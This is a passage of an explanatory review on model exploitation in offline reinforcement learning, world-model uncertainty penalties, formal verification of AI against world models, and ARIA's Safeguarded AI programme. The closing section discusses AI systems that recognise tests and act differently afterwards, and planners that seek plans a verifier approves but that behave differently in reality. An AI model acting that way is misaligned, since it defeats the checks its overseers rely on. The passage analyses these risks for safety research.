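Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where u is never smaller than the model's true error. Let U be a plan's total uncertainty. With a suitable λ, the real return and the predicted return then differ by at most λU, so the penalized score is never higher than the real return and never more than 2λU below it. Let c be the plan with the best penalized score and p any other plan. Then

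real(c) ≥ penalized(c) ≥ penalized(p) ≥ real(p) − 2λU(p)

The chosen plan is therefore nearly as good as any plan whose predicted outcome has little uncertainty. It should also do about as well as the recorded behaviour, because the model ought to be accurate there.

In practice, nobody has an estimate that is certain to always be large enough. The researchers trained an ensemble of networks that each predicted the next state and a standard deviation, and they used the largest standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". The theory also specifies a λ of γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward, which is 99 times that reward when γ is 0.99, but they let the user choose λ instead.

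In *MOReL* (2020), Kidambi and colleagues use a stricter rule that ends an imagined run with a large negative reward if the model is too uncertain about a step. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the practical version trains several networks and treats a step as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends runs in unreliable regions but gives no negative reward, so ending a run deters the optimizer only if continuing would have earned more reward.

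Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while a rule that ends the run does not. Under a penalty, a policy can cross a poorly understood region to reach a large, well-understood reward. The stricter rule would block the crossing even if the reward were worth the risk.

MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 combinations of simulated robot and recorded data. The largest improvement was on a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, with recordings from a fully trained policy and a less skilled one. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance, MOPO averaged 63.3 and MBPO 9.7. The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 38 for MOPO on this task.

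### Scoring generated video

The same idea applies to video models, whose errors are often hallucinated successes. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how reliable each short piece of generated video is. It takes eight generated frames, the actions that produced them, the current camera image and the first image of the run. It outputs a hallucination score H from 0 to 1, where higher means less reliable.

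To train it, the researchers generated video from recorded actions and compared the results with the real recordings. They combined four measures with equal weight: how similar the frames looked to a standard vision network, whether depths matched, whether objects followed the same paths, and general image quality. During policy training, the program changes each reward R to

(1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a segment with a score of 0.5 loses 15% of its reward. Even the worst possible score removes only 30%, so a hallucinated success still earns more than an honest failure with a reward near zero. At this setting the method makes hallucinated successes less attractive than reliable ones but doesn't make them worthless.

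Chen and colleagues tested policies on three groups of LIBERO tasks, again using that simulator in place of the real world. For comparison, they trained policies in the same kind of video model without the reliability score. This was a version of Jiang and colleagues' method that never refitted the video model. The table shows success rates after 200 training steps.

| Task group | Before training in the video model | Without reliability scores | With reliability scores |
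|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The scores raised the average by just under 3 percentage points, and nearly all of the gain came from the Spatial tasks. They made the result on the Goal tasks slightly worse, although α = 1 gave a success rate of 66.2% on those tasks, better than without the scores. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers chose α separately for each group, but the 61.6% in the main comparison matches the fixed setting of 0.3.

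On the Object tasks, the success rate without the scores rose from 50.4% after 80 steps to 54.2% after 120, then fell to 49.6% after 200. With the scores, it stayed between 52.2% and 52.8%. We would expect this pattern if longer training had begun to exploit the video model, but changes this small could also be due to chance.

The researchers also tested the policies on a physical G1 robot, which had to place a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. Across both tasks, the robot succeeded in 27 of 40 trials before training in the video model, 29 after training without the scores and 32 after training with them. The order is promising, but a difference of three successes in 40 trials could easily be due to chance.

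### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

An optimizer that maximizes r − λu can exploit errors in u, just as it can exploit errors in a predictor of transfer. Suppose the robot in the earlier example finds a third plan with a predicted return of 100 and an estimated uncertainty of 1. The plan actually returns 10, but every network in the ensemble confidently makes the same wrong prediction. Its penalized score is 100 − λ, which beats the familiar route and the shortcut at every value of λ, and its lead grows as λ increases. Under the stricter rule in MOReL, the plan would pass the threshold check and receive no penalty.

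Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if u underestimates the true error. That works if u is too small by a similar factor everywhere, but no λ is large enough if u is close to zero where the model is badly wrong.

Different estimates miss different errors. Suppose one network predicts that a robot will stop 5 centimetres from a wall and another predicts 50 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. MOPO's estimate is 1 centimetre because it uses only the standard deviations, while the method of Kidambi and colleagues compares the predictions and finds a difference of 45 centimetres. MOPO's estimate can also be large when the model is right, since an accurate prediction of a random event has a large standard deviation. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such estimates heuristics and notes that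 later researchers tried several alternatives in MOPO.

Some results suggest that poor estimates matter in practice. MOPO did worse than MBPO in only one case, where the hopping robot's data came from a fully trained policy and a less skilled one. MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9. Because the data included expert behaviour, an accurate estimate should have penalized that behaviour only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise observes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance present in its data, although in theory a well-calibrated estimate and a properly tuned λ should prevent this. Neither observation shows that the optimizer sought out places where u was too low, because poor training or a badly chosen λ could produce the same result.

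Chen and colleagues tested their reliability network more directly. People labelled 50 generated segments and judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. Across all pairings of a hallucinated segment with one of the other 32, the network gave the hallucinated one the higher score about 94% of the time. Image quality alone identified the hallucinated segment in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing and fits the finding of Ma and colleagues that good-looking video can be inaccurate. But the segments came from recorded runs with known real outcomes, so the test doesn't show how well the network would judge segments from a policy trained for thousands of steps to get low hallucination scores. The argument that such a policy would find the network's blind spots rests on the general logic of selection, not on this experiment.

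### What caution gives up

Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who propose RENEW, argue that avoiding uncertain regions makes a policy more robust but reduces exploration and performance in new situations. Experiments by Chen and colleagues partly support this. They got their best results on the Spatial and Object tasks with α = 0.3, a weaker penalty than the one that helped on the Goal tasks. They suggest that too strong a penalty discards imagined experience that is still useful despite its visual flaws.

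A moderate penalty can still leave room for new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump as high as possible. The best recorded run scored about 1,800 under the new reward. MOPO averaged about 4,000, while MBPO averaged about 3,000 with much more variation. In a similar test, a four-legged robot that had been recorded running straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO averaged 2,531, slightly above the best recorded run, and MBPO averaged only 14. In both tasks the penalty helped the optimizer find good behaviour that wasn't in the recordings, probably because it discouraged only the unfamiliar actions that the model predicted badly.

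Those tasks reused a familiar body and simulator, so much of what the model had learned still applied. A plan that differs more from the data may be excellent but highly uncertain, and that uncertainty never falls if the optimizer always avoids the plan. The penalty suits situations where a real mistake would be serious, but in those situations a designer also has the fewest ways to find out that the caution was unnecessary.

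Chocolate can't solve a mission that needs behaviour its parts can't produce, however long it searches. Its parts were sufficient for all five missions, so the comparison with neural networks doesn't measure this limit. The transferability approach also restricts the search, by avoiding behaviour that the simulator predicts badly, but its tests on the real robot can reveal that an unfamiliar gait works after all.

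### Pressure to relax the limit

Someone has to choose λ, the rollout length or the set of permitted programs, and choosing by predicted score always favours a looser setting. Lowering λ can never reduce the predicted return of the optimizer's chosen plan. In the example with two plans, lowering it from 4 to 2 raises the predicted return from 60 to 90. Similarly, adding programs to a search can never reduce the best predicted score, because the original programs are still available.

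Researchers can correct for this when real results are easy to get. Janner and colleagues could see that 200-step rollouts produced worse policies than short ones, and Chen and colleagues could compare different penalties, because both groups used a simulator in place of the real world. A developer who can't run such tests sees the benefit of a looser limit immediately but may not see the harm until after deployment.

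Competition could add to the pressure. If a rival offers a robot that works faster or handles more tasks, a developer has a reason to permit behaviour that a strict limit would exclude. A developer whose robots break in front of customers also has a strong reason to keep the limit, but that reason is weaker if failures take years to appear or mostly harm other people. These are arguments about incentives, and none of these experiments tests them.

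## Verifying AI systems against a world model

Penalties, short rollouts and restricted searches make model exploitation less likely, but in practice none of them guarantees anything about the real system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the most capable AI systems need such a guarantee. They want developers to show, before a system acts, that its risk of causing serious harm is below an agreed limit. They think testing alone can't show this, because testers may miss a failure that users or attackers later find. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

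### A model, a specification and a verifier

Their proposal adds three parts to an AI system: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The specification ψ assigns each policy π and world model m a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, for example the probability that a car following π avoids every collision in m. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, say above 0.9999. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each plan the network proposes instead of the network itself.

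The expression ψ(π, m) has the same form as J(π, M), the return that an optimizer maximizes in a simulator. Neither expression includes the real world, so any errors in the model carry over to the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues know this, and they rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design |
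| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, perhaps written by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

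The video models that researchers use to train robots are at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues put handwritten models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems too generous in general, because navigation policies exploited Habitat's sliding rule even though it was handwritten and anyone could read it.

The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate these effects. An over-approximation includes everything the real system might do, and usually some things it would never do. This makes the model less precise, but a plan that is safe under every outcome the model allows is also safe in reality.

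### Proving that a robot stops in time

A small example shows how such a proof works. A wheeled robot drives towards a wall, and the specification requires it always to stay more than 2 centimetres away. At each step the controller reads a distance sensor. If the reading is above 10 centimetres, the controller orders the robot to move 5 centimetres forward. Otherwise it orders the robot to stay still.

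The world model assumes that the sensor reading is within 2 centimetres of the true distance, that a robot ordered to move 5 centimetres moves between 4 and 6, and that a robot ordered to stay still doesn't move.

Suppose the robot is more than 2 centimetres from the wall before some step. If the reading is 10 or less, the robot stays where it is and the specification still holds. If the reading is above 10, the true distance is above 8, so after the move

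distance > (10 − 2) − 6 = 2

The specification therefore holds after the step in both cases. The same argument applies to every later step, so a robot that starts more than 2 centimetres away never gets closer than that. A verifier can check a more complicated controller similarly, by searching for a state from which one step breaks the rule and proving that none exists. The result covers infinitely many starting positions and sequences of sensor errors, which no number of tests could do.

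The ranges in the model make the proof useful. In a simulator with a perfect sensor and moves of exactly 5 centimetres, a controller that kept moving at any reading above 7 would also pass, and a search for the controller that gets closest to the wall would favour it. On the real robot, a reading of 7.1 can mean a true distance of 5.1, and a move of 6 centimetres then hits the wall. The model with ranges includes this case, so the controller fails verification.

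Wider ranges make the robot safer but less useful. If c is the required clearance, e the largest sensor error and m the longest possible move, the controller has to stop the robot at a reading of c + e + m. Because of the sensor error, the robot may then be as far from the wall as

c + m + 2e

With the figures above, this is 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 centimetres. That is good enough if the robot has to come within 15 centimetres of a charger on the wall. If the engineer is less sure of the hardware and allows for sensor errors of 10 centimetres and moves of up to 12, the robot may stop 34 centimetres away. The proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will reach its charger.

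The proof also depends on the ranges being wide enough. On a patch of polished floor, the robot might slide 12 centimetres when ordered to move 5. It would then hit the wall from a true distance of 9 centimetres, even though every step of the proof is correct.

### The chance that the model stays right

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss imperfect models in a footnote. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and the verifier proves that a policy meets its specification over those steps. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

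(1 − ε)ⁿ

The same calculation applies to the overlap between a model's predictions and reality, which can shrink to as little as 1 − δ times its previous value at each step.

| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. The real chance of safety may be much higher, because many model errors are harmless. For example, if the robot is in the middle of the room and moves 7 centimetres when the model predicted 6, nothing bad happens.

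The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε even when the model has made no errors so far. Suppose the model fails exactly once in every 1,000 steps, at a random moment. The chance of an error at any given step is 0.001, but the chance of completing a 1,000-step run without one is zero. If only the overall chance of an error at each step is known, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is also zero here.

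### Errors on the policy that the search selects

More importantly, the argument is valid only if the limit ε holds for the steps taken by the policy that the verifier approved. Engineers usually measure a model's accuracy on recorded behaviour, but search may select a policy that behaves differently.

Suppose the model is always wrong on the polished floor and right everywhere else, and one recorded step in 10,000 took place on that floor. Its measured error rate is 0.0001, which seems to guarantee a 90% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. An optimizer searching the model for the fastest delivery route then picks one that crosses the polished floor at full speed, because the model predicts normal braking there. Every run on this route includes a model error, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Whether the robot crashes depends on what is beyond the polished floor.

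*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives a similar example. A delivery robot in a warehouse trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the data contain none of the forklift traffic there. Delgrange explains that current estimates of a model's error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds once the policy changes. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

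A verifier can remove most unsafe plans and still leave this problem. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 ambitious plans, of which 500 are safe. The verifier approves all the safe plans, but because of errors in the world model it also approves 1% of the unsafe ones, which is 95 plans. Checking has reduced the share of unsafe plans from 95% to 16%. But the system then ranks the approved plans by how good they look, and a plan that looks both safe and unusually good because of a model error is likely to come first, as the controllers with the rare physics bug did.

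One way to avoid this is to prove a limit on the model's error for every state and action, so that the limit holds for any policy. Few models of the physical world come with such a limit. Another way is to measure the error on the chosen policy in real tests. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.00001, engineers would need about 300,000 steps without a model error, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever the policy changed.

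It also helps to verify a policy in a different model from the one it trained in. Training in a model selects for policies that exploit its errors, and a verifier that uses the same model will repeat those errors. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the related, more general point that the value of a model's evaluation as evidence depends on whether the model is independent enough of the system being tested and whether its simulated conditions cover the real ones.

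### Allowing for more than one model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several ways to allow for errors in a model. The simplest in principle is to verify the policy in a set of models. If reality matches any model in the set, the proof applies to reality and ε is unnecessary. Domain randomization optimizes the average result over a random sample of models, while a proof has to cover the worst case in the entire set.

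This approach can handle people, whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely. The model of a road might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the car avoids the pedestrian whichever path they take. A pedestrian 6 metres away could be directly in front of the car two seconds later. Beside a busy pavement, a car that had to allow for this would hardly move. If the model excluded sudden dashes into the road, the car could drive normally, but the proof wouldn't cover someone who does run out.

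Collecting data can narrow the set of world models. Delgrange describes safe policy improvement, a method that keeps all the world models that fit the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is better in every one. But the method needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to large, general environments.

The model can also contain probabilities for what its designers don't know. Suppose they give a 90% probability to a model in which a plan never fails, 9% to one in which it fails 1% of the time, and 1% to one in which it fails half the time. The overall chance of failure is

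0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0059

or about 0.6%. Nearly all of this comes from the least likely model. If its probability should have been 10%, the real risk is above 5%. An optimizer will tend to favour plans whose risks the designers have underrated in this way, for the same reason that it favours plans with overrated rewards.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a range of probabilities when nobody can justify a single one, a situation they call Knightian uncertainty. If the chance of slipping on a crossing is somewhere between 0 and 2%, the verifier has to assume 2%. A plan with 100 crossings is then guaranteed only a 13% chance of finishing without a slip, so the verifier would probably reject it, although the real floor might never cause a slip.

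### Goals that a system can satisfy completely

A fitness score can always be higher, so evolution keeps selecting for more extreme behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications without an upper limit, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which would "relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a robot that has to stay at least 2 centimetres from a wall would score no higher for staying 50 centimetres away.

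The pressure to exploit model errors returns if the system optimizes something else among the plans that pass. Suppose 10,000 plans pass the safety check and deliver a package within 60 seconds. Twenty of them are actually unsafe and look fast only because of a model error. If the system picks the plan that looks fastest, it will probably pick one of the 20. If it picks a passing plan at random, the chance of picking one of them is 0.2%.

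To get this benefit, a developer has to limit the system's ordinary goals as well as its safety specification, and accept a slower delivery. The limit also has to be modest. If the developer asks for delivery within 40 seconds and only 30 plans pass, including all 20 unsafe ones, a plan chosen at random from those 30 will be unsafe two times out of three.

### Checking the model while the system runs

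A program can also check for signs that the model is wrong while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues propose comparing sensor readings with what the model allows, and handing over to a backup controller if they disagree. Switching the system off isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car on a motorway.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough, and a monitor checks part of that condition. Some critics object that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor, but that would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

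A monitor can miss a move that the model rules out, or detect it too late, as the robot near the wall shows. The model allows a move of 4 to 6 centimetres, and the monitor measures the move from two readings, each of which can be off by up to 2 centimetres. The monitor therefore has to accept any measured move from 0 to 10 centimetres, so it might not detect a slide of 9. It will detect a slide of 15, but if the robot was 12 centimetres from the wall, the alarm comes after the collision. The backup controller would have time to act if the slide began in the middle of the room.

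A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If it makes ten checks a second and one in 10,000 gives a false alarm, it will interrupt the robot about every 17 minutes. The backup controller also needs its own proof, which may depend on the same errors in the model. Suppose the model predicts that the backup brakes will stop the robot within 30 centimetres, but on the polished floor they need 80. If the main controller has learned to brake late, the backup won't stop the robot in time.

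With a backup, less has to be proved about the main controller. Some designs require only that its next couple of steps keep the system where the backup can still bring it to safety. The verifier then looks ahead only a few steps at a time, which is much easier than checking an entire task. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another way to shorten the horizon, by approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again at the end.

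Shorter periods don't reduce the total risk by themselves. With ε = 0.001, a run of 100 steps has a 90% guarantee, but ten such runs in a row have the same 37% guarantee as a single run of 1,000 steps. Verifying again helps if it uses new observations to correct the model, or if the system returns to a known safe state before it continues.

### The dispute over formal verification

Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that a mathematical proof is about symbols, and that the real world seldom matches them closely. Engineers used formal tools to check the design of a computer system that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars. The check could rule out certain design faults, but it proved nothing about the landing. Despite enormous investment, no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash. The critics expect the most serious risks from AI, such as engineered diseases or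 mass manipulation, to be much harder to model than a road. They also doubt that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a particular human body.

Supporters reply that a model can be correct without being precise. To prove that a new virus can't infect people, they argue, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells and show that none of them would let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but that is better than letting through a virus that causes a pandemic.

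This is a good example of over-approximation, but the comparison still needs a model of how proteins interact. A system designing new sequences to pass the check would tend to find proteins for which that model is wrong. High accuracy on natural viruses would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on the system's sequences. The check would have to include a margin for error on unfamiliar proteins, and might then block most of them.

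Supporters and critics partly agree about what the approach can do. Supporters say it suits systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. They don't expect it to produce safe chatbots, or to work where the outcome depends on particular people's decisions. Critics accept that formal verification can remove faults from software and support guarantees about rough models over short periods. The two sides disagree mainly about how many of the serious dangers can be modelled usefully, and whether AI tools will make the modelling practical soon enough.

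Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system needs accurate predictions only for the plan it intends to use, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. The system's predictions might also be encoded in a network that nobody can audit.

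They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Other people can then inspect and challenge them, though it may still take a real-world test to show that an explicit assumption is wrong, as it did with Habitat's sliding rule.

### World models written by language models

Much of the hope for formal modelling depends on AI doing the modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models could write world models as computer programs, which people could read and audit. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current language models write such programs.

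In one test, researchers wrote descriptions of nine simple games, along with a reference model of each game that listed its players, states, actions and transition probabilities. Five language models each wrote three versions of every game, for a total of 135. A mechanical audit then checked whether each version ran and was internally consistent, such as whether its probabilities added up to 1. Of the 135 versions, 134 passed, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference.

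To measure partial agreement, the researchers calculated coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduced, and precision, the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supported. They ignored differences in names and compared the games over the first three moves. The standard way to combine the two figures is

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

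The average F1 was 0.37, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 |

All 27 models that Claude Opus 5 wrote passed the audit, but they agreed least with the references because they added so much. For one game with two permitted bids, it wrote a version with four bids and 101 states, although the instructions prohibited inventing bids.

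Whether an addition to the model makes a proof unsafe depends on what is added. Including an accident that could never happen overstates the danger, which only makes the proof stricter. But if the model gives the robot an escape that doesn't exist, the verifier may approve a plan that relies on it. The study didn't separate these two cases.

Omissions are usually more dangerous because a verifier can't protect a person whom the model leaves out. They were also more common when the task was open-ended. Djaffal and colleagues also used 11 situations involving, for example, scarce resources or conflicting authority, and reported detailed scores for nine of them. Only 104 of 135 models passed the audit there. Four of the five language models mostly left out things that the researchers expected, and their average coverage was between 0.21 and 0.38.

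All 135 game models passed a separate automatic checklist of required elements and forbidden assumptions, so the checklist couldn't detect most of the structural differences.

The comparison found 28 exact matches, but some of the other 106 models may still be useful. Some situations allow several reasonable models, and the comparison can penalize a model just for dividing the same game into finer states. Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure how the differences affected planning, and they scored first attempts that no expert had revised. The result is strong evidence that a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation. It is much weaker evidence of what language models could achieve with expert review, which level 3 would require anyway.

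### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and led it until Nora Ammann took over. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks its outputs.

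In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. First, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to building tools for modelling and proof. Second, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

Dalrymple had explained the first decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He expected general AI systems to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, so paying a separate team to develop them had become less worthwhile. ARIA said in the introduction that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

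The programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems because rapid progress had disproved its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing projects on physical systems were to be completed. Guaranteed tools seemed most urgent in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology. None of the reasons given was a failure of world models.

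Ammann also cites an earlier success, HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers proved important software components correct, including a small operating-system core called seL4. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of human work, which grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA expects AI to reduce that work.

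Software is also easier to model than a warehouse or a virus, because a program is a formal object with exact rules. But those rules describe ideal hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Thompson's evolved circuit likewise relied on physical effects that the usual digital model omits. ARIA's funding call for cybersecurity has a separate track for teams that try to break the verified systems, which is one way to look for such gaps.

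Ammann expects the programme to return to physical systems as its tools improve, with engineers certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a single system. She writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme builds tools to help people audit these. Another open problem is showing that a proof applies to the user's particular machine, not a different version of it.

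### Systems that recognize a test

Unlike an evolved controller, a capable AI system may recognize that it is being tested, which affects all of these checks. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a system could behave well during an evaluation because it detects features that occur only in tests, and behave differently afterwards.

Ofria's self-copying programs also came to behave differently in his test environment, but this took many generations of selection. A system that understands what a test is could recognize a new test the first time it sees one. Changing the test inputs might not help if the system can still tell that the situation is artificial.

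A proof that covers every input applies whether or not the system thinks it is being tested, so the system gains nothing by recognizing a test. In the same interview, Dalrymple makes a similar point about training AI to write software. A program can pass a set of test cases without being correct, but a proof has to cover all cases, which makes it much harder to game.

However, a system that can recognize a test may also be able to study the world model and work out where it is wrong. A capable planner could look for a plan that the verifier will approve but that has a different effect in reality. Unlike evolution, it could do this without any failed attempts that might alert the developers.

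Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have proposed limiting this freedom by requiring a proof that the system's answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, so it couldn't choose among valid plans to serve a hidden purpose. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so developers would have to add rules that select one, such as requiring the shortest plan. Proving that no shorter plan exists can be much harder than proving that a given plan is safe.
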